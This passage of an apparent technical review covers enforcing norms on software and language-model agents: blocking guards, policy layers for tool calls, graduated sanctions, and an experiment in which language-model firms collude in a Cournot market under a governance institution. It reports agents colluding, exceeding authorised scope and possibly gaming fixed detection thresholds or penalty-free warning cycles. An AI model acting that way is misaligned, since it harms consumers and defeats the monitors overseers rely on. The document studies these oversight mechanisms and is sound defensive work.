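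The agent uses the same rules to decide what to do. If it wants to bid, it acquires a desire to raise its hand, and if it wants not to bid, it acquires a desire to keep its hand down. The strength of the new desire is the strength of the original one multiplied by the certainty of the context.

This could partly solve N-Jason's problem with names. An institution may oblige an agent to *pay*, an institutional act, when the agent only has a plan for *transferring money*. If the agent knows that the transfer counts as payment, it can find the right plan, whereas an agent using N-Jason without this knowledge would ignore the obligation.

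Under one published rule, an agent that believes a physical fact is false concludes that the corresponding institutional fact is false too. This can lead to contradictions when several acts count as the same institutional act. Suppose raising a hand and nodding both count as bidding. An agent that nods with its hand down would conclude from the nod that it has bid and from the lowered hand that it has not. It should conclude that it has not bid only after ruling out every act that counts as a bid.

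The agent's conclusions may also conflict with what others tell it. Criado and colleagues distinguish *observation-realistic* agents, which keep their existing belief, from *norm-realistic* agents, which replace it with what they have inferred. For institutional facts, the choice should depend on the source. If the governor tells the agent that its bid did not count, it should accept this, because the governor's record determines which bids take effect. If a rival bidder says so, the agent's own inference may be more reliable.

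An agent that reasons locally does not need to query the governor before every act, and it can compare several institutions it might join. But its copy of the rules can be out of date, as a subscriber's beliefs can, so it should still ask the governor when a mistake would be serious.

### Norms in a prompt and norms from a tool

A language-model agent can receive norms in the same two ways. The program around the model can insert the current norms into each prompt, which works like a subscription, or it can offer the governor as a tool for the model to query. Bădică and colleagues describe the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting such agents to tools, and a governor could use it to answer queries.

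The two routes leave different work to the model. If the prompt contains the auction's house rules and a list of events, the model has to work out who has registered, whether the lot is open and who owns the crate before it can tell whether a bid would be a violation. Bădică and colleagues point out that a language model does not answer by logical inference from the facts it has received. It generates a plausible continuation of the text, so it can get the answer wrong even when the prompt contains everything it needs. A governor can do this reasoning itself and return a structured answer, such as:

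`{act: bid, power: yes, permission: no, violation: lose_deposit, state: 42}`

The model then only has to decide how to act on the answer. It can still fail to call the tool, query it about the wrong act or disregard the answer, but the surrounding program can record each of these failures. If a seller's agent receives the answer above and bids anyway, the operator knows that the agent had received the relevant norm. If the model had only the house rules, the operator could not easily tell a deliberate violation from a mistake in reasoning. The program can also send the query itself before every bid, so that the check does not depend on the model calling the tool.

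Outdated answers are a particular problem for agents based on language models. A BDI agent can delete a belief when a permission ends, but an earlier "permission: yes" stays in a language model's prompt unless the program removes it, and it may contradict a later answer. Facts can also be lost between sessions, because a new session starts without the old prompt. An agent that wins a crate in the morning and starts a new session after lunch will have no record that it must pay by five o'clock unless the program supplies one. The program should therefore fetch all outstanding obligations from the governor at the start of each session and replace answers in the prompt when they change.

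The market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cannot show whether a structured answer works better than a written norm, because its run-time institution also penalized violations. A fair comparison would give the same model the same norms and penalties in both forms. The structured answer should help most when a norm depends on a long series of events, as the wireless grid's sharing norm does, and much less when the rule is simple and the agent can gain by breaking it.

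## Blocking violations before they happen

An agent can still place a bid after learning from the governor that the rules forbid it. If the institution controls the channel through which agents act, it can use regimentation, which blocks the bid before it takes effect.

The main argument for blocking is that some harms cannot be undone. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a robot dropping an object, colliding with something or applying too much force. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) adds commands that delete, overwrite, send or publish something. The program it describes, also called Agentao, stands between a language-model agent and its user's computer. For irreversible commands, the paper calls for confirmation beforehand and *fail-closed* execution, which blocks an action if the check cannot run.

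The other argument is that some agents do not respond to penalties. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) reports a consensus among researchers that agents in open systems may break a norm if they judge that the benefit outweighs the penalty. Some agents have no penalty to weigh, such as a language-model agent whose next session starts with no record of the fine. Stating a limit does not always stop agents either. In several incidents in 2026, AI laboratories' own agents acted outside the scope the laboratories had authorised.

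### Governors that filter messages

In an electronic institution that runs on AMELI, each outside agent has its own governor, and all its messages go through it. *A Distributed Architecture for Norm-Aware Agent Societies* compares governors to chaperones. A governor tracks which scene its agent is in and how far the conversation has got, and it passes on only the messages that the protocol allows at that point. The agent chooses among those messages and fills in details such as the price.

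A protocol alone can be too permissive, for example by letting agents who owe money leave an auction room. García-Camino and colleagues therefore add norms that depend on what has happened. In their example, once a buyer agrees to pay 1,200 for a car, the institutional state contains an obligation to pay and a prohibition on asking to leave the payment scene. If the buyer asks to leave anyway, the system records an attempt, which becomes a valid message only if the rules confirm it. The designer decides whether an invalid attempt is only discarded or also brings a sanction.

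Message filtering can stop an agent from sending a message but cannot make it send one, so the governor cannot force a buyer to pay. It can, however, close the exit to keep the buyer out of the next auction until he pays. This does not work on a buyer who disconnects and never comes back.

The usual objection to filtering is that it admits only what the designers foresaw. In *Constraint Rule-based Programming of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues call electronic institutions strict for this reason. They argue that a forbidden action sometimes opens up possibilities the designers never noticed, and that the benefit, perhaps to everyone, can exceed the penalty. If a buyer discovers that a crate is stolen but the payment scene has no message for reporting theft, his governor will discard the warning.

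This objection applies more to lists of allowed messages than to blocking itself. If a governor instead blocked only a few explicitly prohibited messages, the warning would get through, but so would any harmful message the designer failed to foresee. It therefore makes sense to list the allowed messages when an unforeseen one could do serious damage, and to list the prohibited ones when such damage is unlikely.

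### What a good guard does

*Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) defines exactly how much freedom blocking takes away. It models a system as a finite set of states with transitions between them. Each state is labelled with the facts that are true in it and has at least one possible next state. A *history* is a finite path through the states, and a *run* is an infinite one.

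A *guard* is a function G that takes the history so far, h, and returns G(h), the set of next states that remain allowed. A good guard meets three requirements:

- Every run that it leaves possible complies with the norm.
- Every run that complies with the norm remains possible.
- It always leaves at least one next state, so the system never reaches a *deadlock*.

Let N be the set of compliant runs, and Runs(G) the set of runs that the guard leaves possible. If some run complies with the norm, a deadlock-free guard *enforces* the norm when

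∅ ≠ Runs(G) ⊆ N

and enforces it *perfectly* when

Runs(G) = N

Guards can also be ordered by how much freedom they leave. G′ is at least as general as G, written G ≤ G′, if G(h) ⊆ G′(h) for every history h. Enforcement is *optimal* if no other deadlock-free guard enforces the norm and allows strictly more runs.

A guard can allow a step after one history and block the same step after another. In the wireless grid, a guard could let Bob receive a chunk only if he has sent one since his last receipt. A designer who instead removed transitions from the system in advance would have to either always allow a given transition or never allow it.

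Every norm also has a *canonical guard*, which allows a step if at least one compliant run begins with the history so far followed by that step. Alechina and colleagues prove that if this guard is deadlock-free and enforces the norm, it is optimal. If it does not enforce the norm, no guard can do so perfectly. Designers can therefore use the canonical guard to check whether blocking can enforce a norm perfectly.

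### "Eventually" and "always"

One of the paper's examples has two states, s0, where a fact p is false, and s1, where p is true. From s0 the system can stay or move to s1, and once in s1, it stays there. If p means "the buyer has paid", the norm "eventually p" requires the buyer to pay at some point.

A guard that always returns {s1} enforces this norm by making the buyer pay at the next step, but it also blocks the lawful option of waiting one step and then paying. A guard that returns both states after s0 allows all lawful behavior, but it also lets the buyer wait forever.

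No guard can both enforce this norm and allow every lawful run. Waiting n steps and then paying is lawful for every n, so a guard that allows all these runs must always allow one more step of waiting, which lets the buyer never pay. There is also no least restrictive guard that enforces the norm, because a guard that allows eleven steps of waiting gives the buyer more freedom than one that allows ten, and so on without end. The designer therefore has to choose a deadline. If the norm is "pay within ten steps", a guard can block every violation without blocking any lawful run.

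Even then, the guard has to stop the agent from waiting any longer when the deadline arrives. An auction house can do this by debiting the buyer's account, but a governor that only filters messages cannot, so the theory assumes more control here than AMELI has.

The other example has six states:

```
s0 → s1 → s2 → s3   (the system then stays in s3)
s0 → s4 → s5        (the system then stays in s5)
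```

The fact p is false in s3 and true everywhere else, and the norm is "always p". For example, p could mean that a robot is outside a hospital ward it must not enter, with s1 and s2 as a one-way corridor into the ward. The only lawful run from s0 goes through s4 to s5. A guard that blocks s1 leaves only this run, so it enforces the norm perfectly.

Entering s1 breaks no rule, because p is still true in s1 and s2. The guard must still block it because every run through s1 ends in s3, where the violation occurs. If the agent is told only that "s1 is forbidden", it won't find a rule against s1, so the refusal should identify the violation in s3.

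"Always p" is a *safety* norm, meaning that any violation happens at a definite moment. "Eventually p" is a *liveness* norm, which no finite history can violate. Alechina and colleagues prove that guards with enough lookahead can enforce every safety norm perfectly. Such guards can also enforce liveness norms wherever compliance is possible, but in general only by forbidding some lawful runs.

### How far ahead to look

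The *lookahead* is the number of steps beyond the current state that a guard examines. In the hospital example, a guard with a lookahead of three finds s3 at the end of the corridor and blocks s1. With a lookahead of two, it finds only s1 and s2, where p is true, so it lets the robot in. At the next step it finds s3 and has no lawful state left to return, so the robot is stuck in the corridor even though it hasn't broken any rule.

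For "always p", a lookahead equal to the number of states is enough, because a lawful run of that many steps must repeat a state and so form a loop. This lookahead can be long in a large system, and some norms need one as long as the longest path that never repeats a state.

If the system can always remain in its current state, a lookahead of one is enough to enforce "always p", as long as p is true at the start. An auction server can do this by refusing a bid, which leaves everything as it was. A car at speed cannot remain in its current state, so lookahead matters much more for machines that move than for software that processes requests.

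Designers can avoid searching ahead at run time by preparing a list of forbidden states:

1. List every state in which p is false.
2. Add every state whose next states are all on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

In the hospital example, the list begins with s3 and then gains s2 and s1. It never includes s0, because s0 also leads to s4. At run time, the guard only has to refuse states on the list. Preparing the list takes time at most proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions.

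Alechina and colleagues claim the same result for norms that refer to the next state, such as "whenever p is true, q must be true at the next step". A list of states is not enough to enforce these norms, because a state without q is a violation only if p was true just before. The guard also needs a record of whether p was true. An institutional state can keep this record by holding the pending duty as a fluent.

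Handwritten guards are harder to check. If the guard is an arbitrary formula about the past and future, the paper's best bound on the time to check for deadlock is doubly exponential. If the formula has a single operator about the past, the check needs only a moderate amount of memory, but known methods can still take exponential time. If the formula mentions only facts about one state, the check takes polynomial time. Designers should therefore generate guards by a method that guarantees the result, or keep handwritten guards very simple.

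These results all assume a complete model of what the system can do and a perfect record of what it has done, and open systems usually provide neither. They also assume that the guard controls every transition, including those that depend on the environment. A real guard that can stop a robot from driving off still cannot prevent a person from stepping in front of the robot.

### Which norms to block

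A norm is a good candidate for blocking if it meets all of these conditions:

- The institution controls the action.
- The governor can tell at the moment of the attempt that the action would be a violation.
- A sanction would not repair the harm or would not deter the agent.
- The agent still has a lawful next step after the block.

The table applies them to norms from the auction, the hospital, the wireless grid and the university.

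| Norm | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A seller may not bid on her own lot | Block | The server handles every bid, and the record names the owner |
| A robot may not enter the ward | Block, along with any step that leads there unavoidably | Harm to a patient may be permanent |
| A buyer must pay | Set a deadline, then debit the account or close the exit | A guard can enforce the norm perfectly only if it has a deadline |
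| A handset may not receive twice in a row | Sanction | The institution cannot stop a broadcast, and its record may be wrong |
| A lecturer must return proper feedback | Set a deadline, then sanction after a person has checked | Software cannot judge the quality of feedback |

The seller's bid meets the third condition only if her deposit is too small to deter her or the auction house cannot compensate the buyers she outbid. Otherwise a sanction would be enough, and it would still let her bid in the rare case where doing so is justified.

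Mistakes also cost more when a system blocks. An auction house can refund a penalty that it imposed in error, but a buyer whose lawful bid it blocked has lost the lot once the hammer falls. Let q be the probability that an act the governor flags is really a violation, H the harm that would remain after any sanction and compensation, and B the cost of blocking a lawful act. Blocking is worthwhile if

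qH > (1 − q)B

If nine out of ten flagged acts are violations, blocking is worthwhile unless a wrongful block does more than nine times the remaining harm. Unreliable reports lower that proportion, so a norm that looked suitable for blocking may be better enforced through sanctions.

When q is low and H is high, the governor can hold the action and ask a person. This is a good compromise as long as it happens rarely, because a person who has to approve every action will probably stop reading the requests.

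### Policy layers for language-model agents

Language-model agents are comparatively easy to block, because all their actions are tool calls. A *policy layer* in the surrounding program checks each call before it runs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a language for writing these checks. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, a rule can check whether the recipient is a relative and, if not, ask the user to confirm. A rule can also end the task, carry out a prescribed action or make the model reconsider.

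Wang and colleagues tested handwritten rules on a simulated household robot. Without the rules, the robot completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a hazard category. With them, it completed none in any of the ten categories, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

Their test on a programming agent gives a better idea of false alarms. The agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent had not written the faulty code that the instructions called for. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run. If the rules had blocked every flagged program automatically, more than one in six blocks would have been unnecessary.

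Rules written by a language model were cruder. A rule against dangerous spills banned pouring altogether, so the robot could not water a houseplant. A driving rule made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres. In guard theory's terms, such rules may enforce a norm, but they are far from enforcing it perfectly.

### Rules that depend on history

According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), typical rules inspect only the pending call and perhaps a flag set earlier in the session. Such rules can limit the size of a payment, but enforcing a policy that spans several steps requires the session's history. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy engine that works much like a canonical guard. It permits a call only if the calls so far, followed by the new one, could start a sequence that the policy allows. This ensures that the policy still allows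 some way to continue, but not that the tools will return the results needed to do so.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, deal with uncertain results by treating the task as a game in which the agent chooses a call and the environment chooses the outcome. Their system blocks any call that breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable. In their main example, a company's travel manual requires a distance check before any booking and bans flights of less than 500 km. The ban becomes the formula

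`G(distance_small(x,y) → G ¬booked_flight(x,y))`

where G means "always" and ¬ means "not". Once a check has shown that the route from x to y is short, the agent may never book a flight on it. The variables keep a short route from blocking flights on other routes.

MENTOR also prevents the agent from declaring the task finished while a duty, such as the booking itself, is open. As with the prohibition on leaving the payment scene, the agent could still avoid the duty by making harmless calls forever. In the main tests, MENTOR therefore lets the agent finish after 25 calls even if duties remain open.

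Their experiments also show that a blocked agent may not find a lawful next step even when one exists. In one task, a user asked for a business-class seat that the manual did not allow. AgentSpec rules blocked the request in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and in five runs the agent booked nothing, although an economy seat would have been lawful. In another task, a language model judge blocked 50 calls in a row because it wrongly required the user's confirmation. MENTOR instead returns the rule and a call that would be allowed, such as the same booking in economy class. Anand and colleagues generated the AgentSpec rules with their own translation method, so the comparison may understate AgentSpec's performance.

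A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it correctly, within the manual's rules, in all five attempts. On airline tasks, MENTOR raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 34% to 61%. On retail tasks, it raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate only from 23% to 26%, which is within the margin of error. Most retail tasks still failed at least once, so the system improves compliance but does not come close to guaranteeing a correct result.

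### False alarms, delay and wrong rules

*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) compares putting a policy in an agent's prompt with checking the agent's calls from outside. In tests designed to provoke violations, agents without the policy made forbidden calls in over 98% of cases. Adding the policy to the prompt sharply reduced violations, but many remained. A separate model trained to enforce the policy did better, though it rejected 6% to 7.5% of harmless requests.

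False alarm rates matter because most requests in ordinary use are harmless. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that catch most attacks but raise an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs. Suppose one run in a hundred is an attack and such a monitor catches 90% of attacks. In 1,000 runs, it would flag nine attacks and about 290 harmless runs, so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct. Operators could log these alarms for later review, but blocking every flagged run would stop nearly a third of the agent's harmless work.

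Blocking can also help an agent do its job. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that short checks on a call's arguments and the database can raise the task success rate. Without these checks, an agent may make an unnoticed forbidden change that makes the task impossible to complete.

Delay is rarely a problem if the check is ordinary code. AgentSpec takes one to three milliseconds to evaluate its conditions, while the agents run for 10 to 25 seconds. *AgentWall* (2026) reports an average of 0.198 milliseconds for a similar layer. In one of its tests, the layer decided in under half a millisecond but refused a command to delete a temporary folder when it should have asked the user. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) also reports a figure below one millisecond, but it applied the checks to completed records, so it did not test how agents react to being blocked. None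 of these figures includes the time a person takes to answer a request for confirmation, which can easily exceed the time taken by the rest of the task.

The rules themselves are a more serious source of error. For *Soteria* (2026), researchers translated the policy documents of several benchmarks into formal rules, spending a few hours on each. While auditing the results, they found and corrected wrong or missing rules. If they made these corrections on the same tasks they used for scoring, the scores would be better than a company could expect from the first version of its rules. MENTOR's designers let language models write the rules and test them against invented examples, but concede that agreement with the examples does not prove the rules correct.

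A check before an action also cannot catch what goes wrong during it. In 1,000 simulated robot trials, Qin and colleagues' system blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they started. The other methods they compared that checked actions in advance did about equally well. None of those methods detected violations that arose after a permitted action had begun, whereas a monitor that kept running detected 61.3%. When conditions changed during an action, the full system reduced the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%.

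## Allowing violations and sanctioning them

Sanctioning, unlike blocking, allows for the rare cases in which somebody ought to break a rule, such as when a buyer withholds payment for a stolen crate. In mWater, the electronic market for water rights, a farmer might need a neighbour's water to put out a fire. Being fined afterwards would harm him less than being unable to pump the water.

Criado and colleagues give three reasons for leaving violations possible: an institution cannot control every action, agents may gain by breaking a norm, and an agent may break a norm to make the organisation work better. Personal gain is a reason to expect violations rather than to welcome them, and they concede that it leads to corruption. They also describe mixed systems, which block violations that would damage the system and sanction the rest.

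The right size for a penalty depends on whether the designer wants to charge agents for the harm they cause or to stop violations altogether. If a violation costs other people 100 euros, a fine of 100 euros makes it worthwhile only for an agent that gains more than the others lose. Economists call such a charge Pigouvian. A fine larger than any possible gain also stops violations that would gain the agent more than the others lose. In *Institutional AI*, the framework paper behind the market experiment, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) call their sanctions Pigouvian but require them to exceed the largest gain from a violation, so the sanctions are deterrents. Deterrence suits collusion between firms, which is rarely justified, much better than it suits the farmer's case.

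### Who detects and who punishes

In *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) distinguish enforcement by a central authority, by other agents and by the agent itself. They divide enforcement among five roles. A detector notices an act, an evaluator judges it and picks a sanction, and an executor applies the sanction. A controller then checks whether sanctions change behaviour, and a legislator revises the rules.

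Their programming language, NPL(s), keeps sanctions separate from norms. In one example, Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she misses the deadline, the program evaluates this rule:

`sanction-rule sr1(A,V) : not emergency(A) -> sanction(A,fine(V)) .`

Alice pays the fine V unless she is in an emergency. The exception removes the fine but not her obligation. A broad term such as "emergency" can cover cases that the rule's author never imagined, but somebody has to decide what counts as one, and if Alice decides, she can always avoid the fine.

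Another norm gives Bob two seconds to collect Alice's fine, and a rule removes him from the system if he fails. Such a chain has to end with something the institution can do by itself, or every enforcer would need another enforcer. In the published example, Bob's duty also depends on a separate fact that sets a multiplier for the fine. Without that fact, the program would record Alice's fine but oblige nobody to collect it.

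A sanction can be a corrective step rather than a punishment. Yan and colleagues apply their language to a laboratory yoghurt plant, where an agent that misjudges the flow through a valve has to correct its estimate. After three violations in a row, the valve cleans itself, and after five, the plant stops sending orders to that filling station or calls a technician. They have not yet measured how well the plant performs under these rules.

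The grievance procedure in mWater can also identify an offender whom the victim did not accuse. In an example from Criado and colleagues, user A makes an unregistered sale to B and then sells the same water right to C for an overlapping period. C registers the purchase, finds no water and files a grievance against B. A jury hears both parties, concludes that A and B broke the registration rule and that A sold the same right twice, and sanctions A and B. An automatic fine on the accused would have missed A, who caused the conflict. The procedure works only if agents have lasting identities, since nobody can summon an anonymous seller.

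Other agents can also punish offenders or refuse to deal with them. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares eight arrangements in a simulated market of 18 agents that run on the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produces one good, needs two others, and can cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. After the first 50 rounds, programs that always cheat begin to join, until there are 16. The table gives the honest agents' average utility, summed over the rounds, for six of the arrangements.

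| Arrangement | How it deals with cheating | Rounds 1–50 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out the trade if both sides agree | 359 | 1,556 |
| Cutting links | Agents stop trading with cheats | 339 | 1,352 |
| Governance graph | A program detects, fines and suspends | 318 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | Agents can only warn one another | 318 | 1,209 |
| Complaints | Victims pay a fee, and an adjudicator decides | 206 | 852 |
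| Peer punishment | An agent pays 1 to make another lose 3 | 189 | 685 |

Ng and Shen ran each arrangement once, so chance may explain some of the gaps. They attribute the failure of peer punishment to free-riding, with each agent leaving the expense of punishing to others, but this does not fit the results well. If nobody had punished anybody, the market should have done about as well as the one with messages only. It did far worse even before the cheating programs arrived, which suggests that the agents punished one another too much.

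Another experiment gives little reason to rely on peer punishment among language-model agents. In a game where four players contribute to a shared pot, the option to punish others raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the same option lowered language-model agents' final contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

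The governance graph did no better than messages alone until the cheating programs joined. Fines cannot deter a program that always cheats, so the graph's later advantage, if it was not chance, probably came from suspending those programs. Mediation did best. It is a voluntary form of blocking, because two traders who both use the mediator give up their ability to cheat for that trade.

### Escalation and the way back

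A *governance graph* sets out how penalties grow and how an agent regains its standing. Its nodes are standings, such as "active" or "suspended", and its edges are the permitted moves between them. Each edge has a trigger and a waiting time before it can apply to the same agent again. A public file, the manifest, contains the graph and the size of every penalty. Pierucci and colleagues compare three designs:

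- Two standings, active and suspended, need about three parameters. A small pricing anomaly brings the same suspension as a blatant cartel.
- A third standing, warned, brings the number to about nine and separates first offenders from repeat offenders.
- A fourth standing, fined, brings it to eighteen or more, with separate ways back from each penalty.

A system whose only sanction is suspension can fail in two ways. Cautious agents may avoid lawful acts that look suspicious, while bold ones may accept an occasional suspension and keep breaking the norms. Graduated sanctions that start with a warning limit the harm from a faulty detector, because a mistaken warning has little effect on an agent. Sanctioned agents also need a way to regain their standing, because an agent that can never regain it has no further reason to follow the norms.

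In their market experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use the four-level ladder. A warning carries no financial penalty. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and a suspension can remove a firm from the market for five rounds. Penalties can expire, and two clean rounds earn a firm a credit that lowers the fine by one level. A firm can hold up to three credits.

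This leniency could let a firm collude until it receives a warning, behave for two rounds and start again. Under a published notice, further concerns put a rehabilitated firm back under review, so its next offence would again bring only a warning. In the runs with sanctions, the first sanction took effect in about the fifth round. If a firm could repeatedly collude for five rounds and then behave for two, it would keep most of the gain and never pay a fine. The designers list such penalty-free cycles among the weaknesses that future tests should look for. A graph could close this loophole by making each warning last longer than the one before.

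Penalties that start only at a threshold have a similar weakness. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reports a test in which a language-model merchant tried to exploit the tolerance built into a reputation system. Harm to consumers was 0.52 to 0.71 when penalties came only at a threshold, because the merchant could profit between penalties. It was 0.24 to 0.35 when every complaint beyond the tolerated level lowered the merchant's reputation.

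### When a penalty deters

The framework paper requires only that a sanction exceed the gain from a violation, which assumes that the institution detects every violation. For the market experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues allow for missed ones and give this condition:

pS ≥ Δπ

- p is the chance that the evidence triggers a sanction within the monitoring window.
- S is the expected loss from the sanction, including any later losses it leads to.
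- Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding rather than competing.

In the Cournot markets they study, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Their experiment follows one by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which two firms make two products and each product sells at 100 minus half its total output. Suppose firm 1 can make product A for 40 and product B for 50, and firm 2's costs are the reverse.

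If the firms compete, each makes 46.7 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 26.7 of the other, and earns 1,444 per round. This is the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, because neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output. If they divide the market, each makes 60 units of the product it can make more cheaply and none of the other, and earns 1,800. Each firm therefore gains Δπ = 356 per round by dividing the market.

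Suppose a colluding firm has a 50% chance of being sanctioned within ten rounds, and the sanction costs it 1,000. Then pS is 500, which is more than 356, so under the published condition the firm should not collude. But over those ten rounds the firm would gain 3,556 and expect to lose only 500.

The condition compares a gain per round with a chance measured over several rounds. With a window of W rounds, the gain has to cover the same period:

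pS ≥ WΔπ

The sanction must then be at least 7,111, ten times the 711 that the published condition requires. This is somewhat stricter than necessary if a firm stops colluding once caught, since it misses part of the gain. A designer can instead use the chance of a sanction in each round, h, and require hS ≥ Δπ. A 6.7% chance per round gives a 50% chance of at least one sanction over ten rounds, and the sanction must then be at least 5,310.

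By the same arithmetic, the experiment's fines have to be frequent to cancel the gain from dividing the market. A fine of 35% takes 630 from a firm that earns 1,800, which cancels less than two rounds of gain, and a fine of 100% cancels about five. According to one published notice, a firm in round 25 faced fines of 100% but had last been fined in round 11. If it had divided the market ever since, it would have made a large net gain. A five-round suspension costs a competing firm 7,222, or about twenty rounds of gain, but with only two firms it also gives the other a monopoly in both products.

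Deterrence depends on how likely the agent believes a sanction is. In the experiments in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents read only that a fine is "unlikely but possible", "possible" or "likely". The researchers treat these as chances of 20%, 50% and 80%, but an agent may interpret them differently.

The gain from colluding also depends on who is in the market. Pierucci and colleagues argue that a designer has to verify a governance graph only once, however many agents join, whereas checking the agents themselves means examining every pair. But verifying the graph includes checking that sanctions exceed gains, which change with the population. In a simple market with one product and equal costs, two firms earn 12.5% more by acting as a joint monopoly than by competing, while five firms earn 80% more. Larger cartels are harder to hold together, but fines set to deter two firms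 may still be too small to deter five.

### The Cournot market experiment

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used three language models from 2025: GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the others. They ran each of these six configurations fifteen times, for 90 runs per condition. They prompted each firm to maximise its long-run profit. Firms saw up to 30 rounds of market history and kept written notes from one round to the next, but could not message each other.

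The experiment compared three conditions:

- *Ungoverned* firms had no rules against collusion.
- Firms under a *written prohibition* read a text that banned coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production. It added that somebody might monitor their decisions, but no penalty followed.
- Firms under the *institution* faced the governance graph and received a notice every round. It gave their standing, the other firm's standing, the kinds of behaviour under scrutiny and advice on how to recover.

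A detector called the Oracle checked the market history against fixed thresholds without using a language model. It looked for large output changes in the same direction, nearly identical outputs over several rounds, high concentration and high specialisation. When it opened a case, a second program, the Controller, moved the firm along an edge of the graph, applied the penalty and recorded both in a permanent log. The institution changed a firm's chosen quantities only when it suspended the firm, which set its production to zero.

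The designers scored each run for collusion from 0 to 4, based on how far both concentration and specialisation exceeded their values at the Cournot–Nash equilibrium. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, which for two firms ranges from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for a monopoly. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's output across products, divided by the mean. Concentration more than 80% above equilibrium is enough for "severe", the highest tier, and any smaller excess is enough for tier 1.

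| Outcome | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean excess concentration | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Mean excess specialisation (higher firm) | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The institution had the lowest mean tier in all six configurations, between 1.53 and 2.07. The prohibition barely changed the overall average, but its effect varied by model. It lowered the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself, and raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini played itself.

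Across its 90 runs, the institution issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It refused another 244 suspension requests because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough. It granted 30 credits, and firms used 24 of them. The institution took at least one enforcement action in 81 of the 90 runs, so the published threat of sanctions did not by itself keep most markets free of violations. The firms seem to have changed course after warnings and fines, rather than because they worked out in advance that collusion would be unprofitable.

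### How far to trust the result

The biggest doubt is about what the experiment measured, because firms could improve their score without competing. The detector checks for concentration and specialisation, firms receive notices to diversify, and the collusion tier depends on the same two measures.

In the market worked through above, suppose each firm makes 27.5 units of each product. Total output of each product falls from 73.3 units at equilibrium to 55, the price rises from 63.33 to 72.50, and each firm earns 1,512 instead of 1,444. But every market share is 50% and neither firm specialises, so the outcome measure would put the run in tier 0, "no evidence", although the detector's check for identical outputs might catch these firms.

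The results table does not include prices or total output, either of which would help show whether the institution lowered prices. Profits were 16% lower under the institution than in ungoverned markets, but this does not settle the question. Part of the difference comes from fines, and moving from full market division to the even split would also cut each firm's profit by 16%. The experiment is good evidence that the institution reduced market division, but much weaker evidence that it lowered prices.

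It is also unclear which part of the institution worked. Its notices combined a threat with feedback and specific advice, and the prohibition had no equivalent. A firm told every round to diversify might do so without any fine. The designers also screened several versions of the institution to choose its fines and credits, then fixed them before collecting the reported results. They used only one text for the prohibition, and a prompt tuned with similar care might have done better.

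The smallest published p-values, around 10⁻¹⁸, make the statistical evidence look stronger than it is, because they treat every run as independent although runs of the same configuration share models and prompts. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge this and also run a test that counts each configuration once. All six configurations changed in the same direction, which would happen with a probability of 2 in 64, or 0.031, if the institution made no difference. This is the lowest p-value the test can give with six configurations. The six are not fully independent either, because they contain only three models.

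They acknowledge that a market with two firms is a narrow test and that fixed thresholds are brittle, since firms could learn to game them. They call for tests with three or more firms, direct communication and more models. They also present the notices as part of the institution, which is reasonable for an operator who wants to adopt the whole institution but does not show that the fines were necessary.

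The closest thing to an independent replication is Ng and Shen's market, which used a governance graph adapted from this one. In a single run, the market with the graph finished 6.5% above the market with messages only. It also had the most even distribution of wealth among the arrangements whose inequality is reported in the text. But its detector tolerated cheating in up to 40% of an agent's recent trades, so a careful cheat could have avoided every penalty.

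### Prohibitions and penalties in other markets

Other experiments had different results on how well a written prohibition works. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), where firms set prices rather than quantities, an instruction against collusion was very effective and pushed prices below the competitive equilibrium, almost to the cost of production. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that such prompts steered GPT-5.4, a newer model than those in the Cournot experiment, more effectively than another model.

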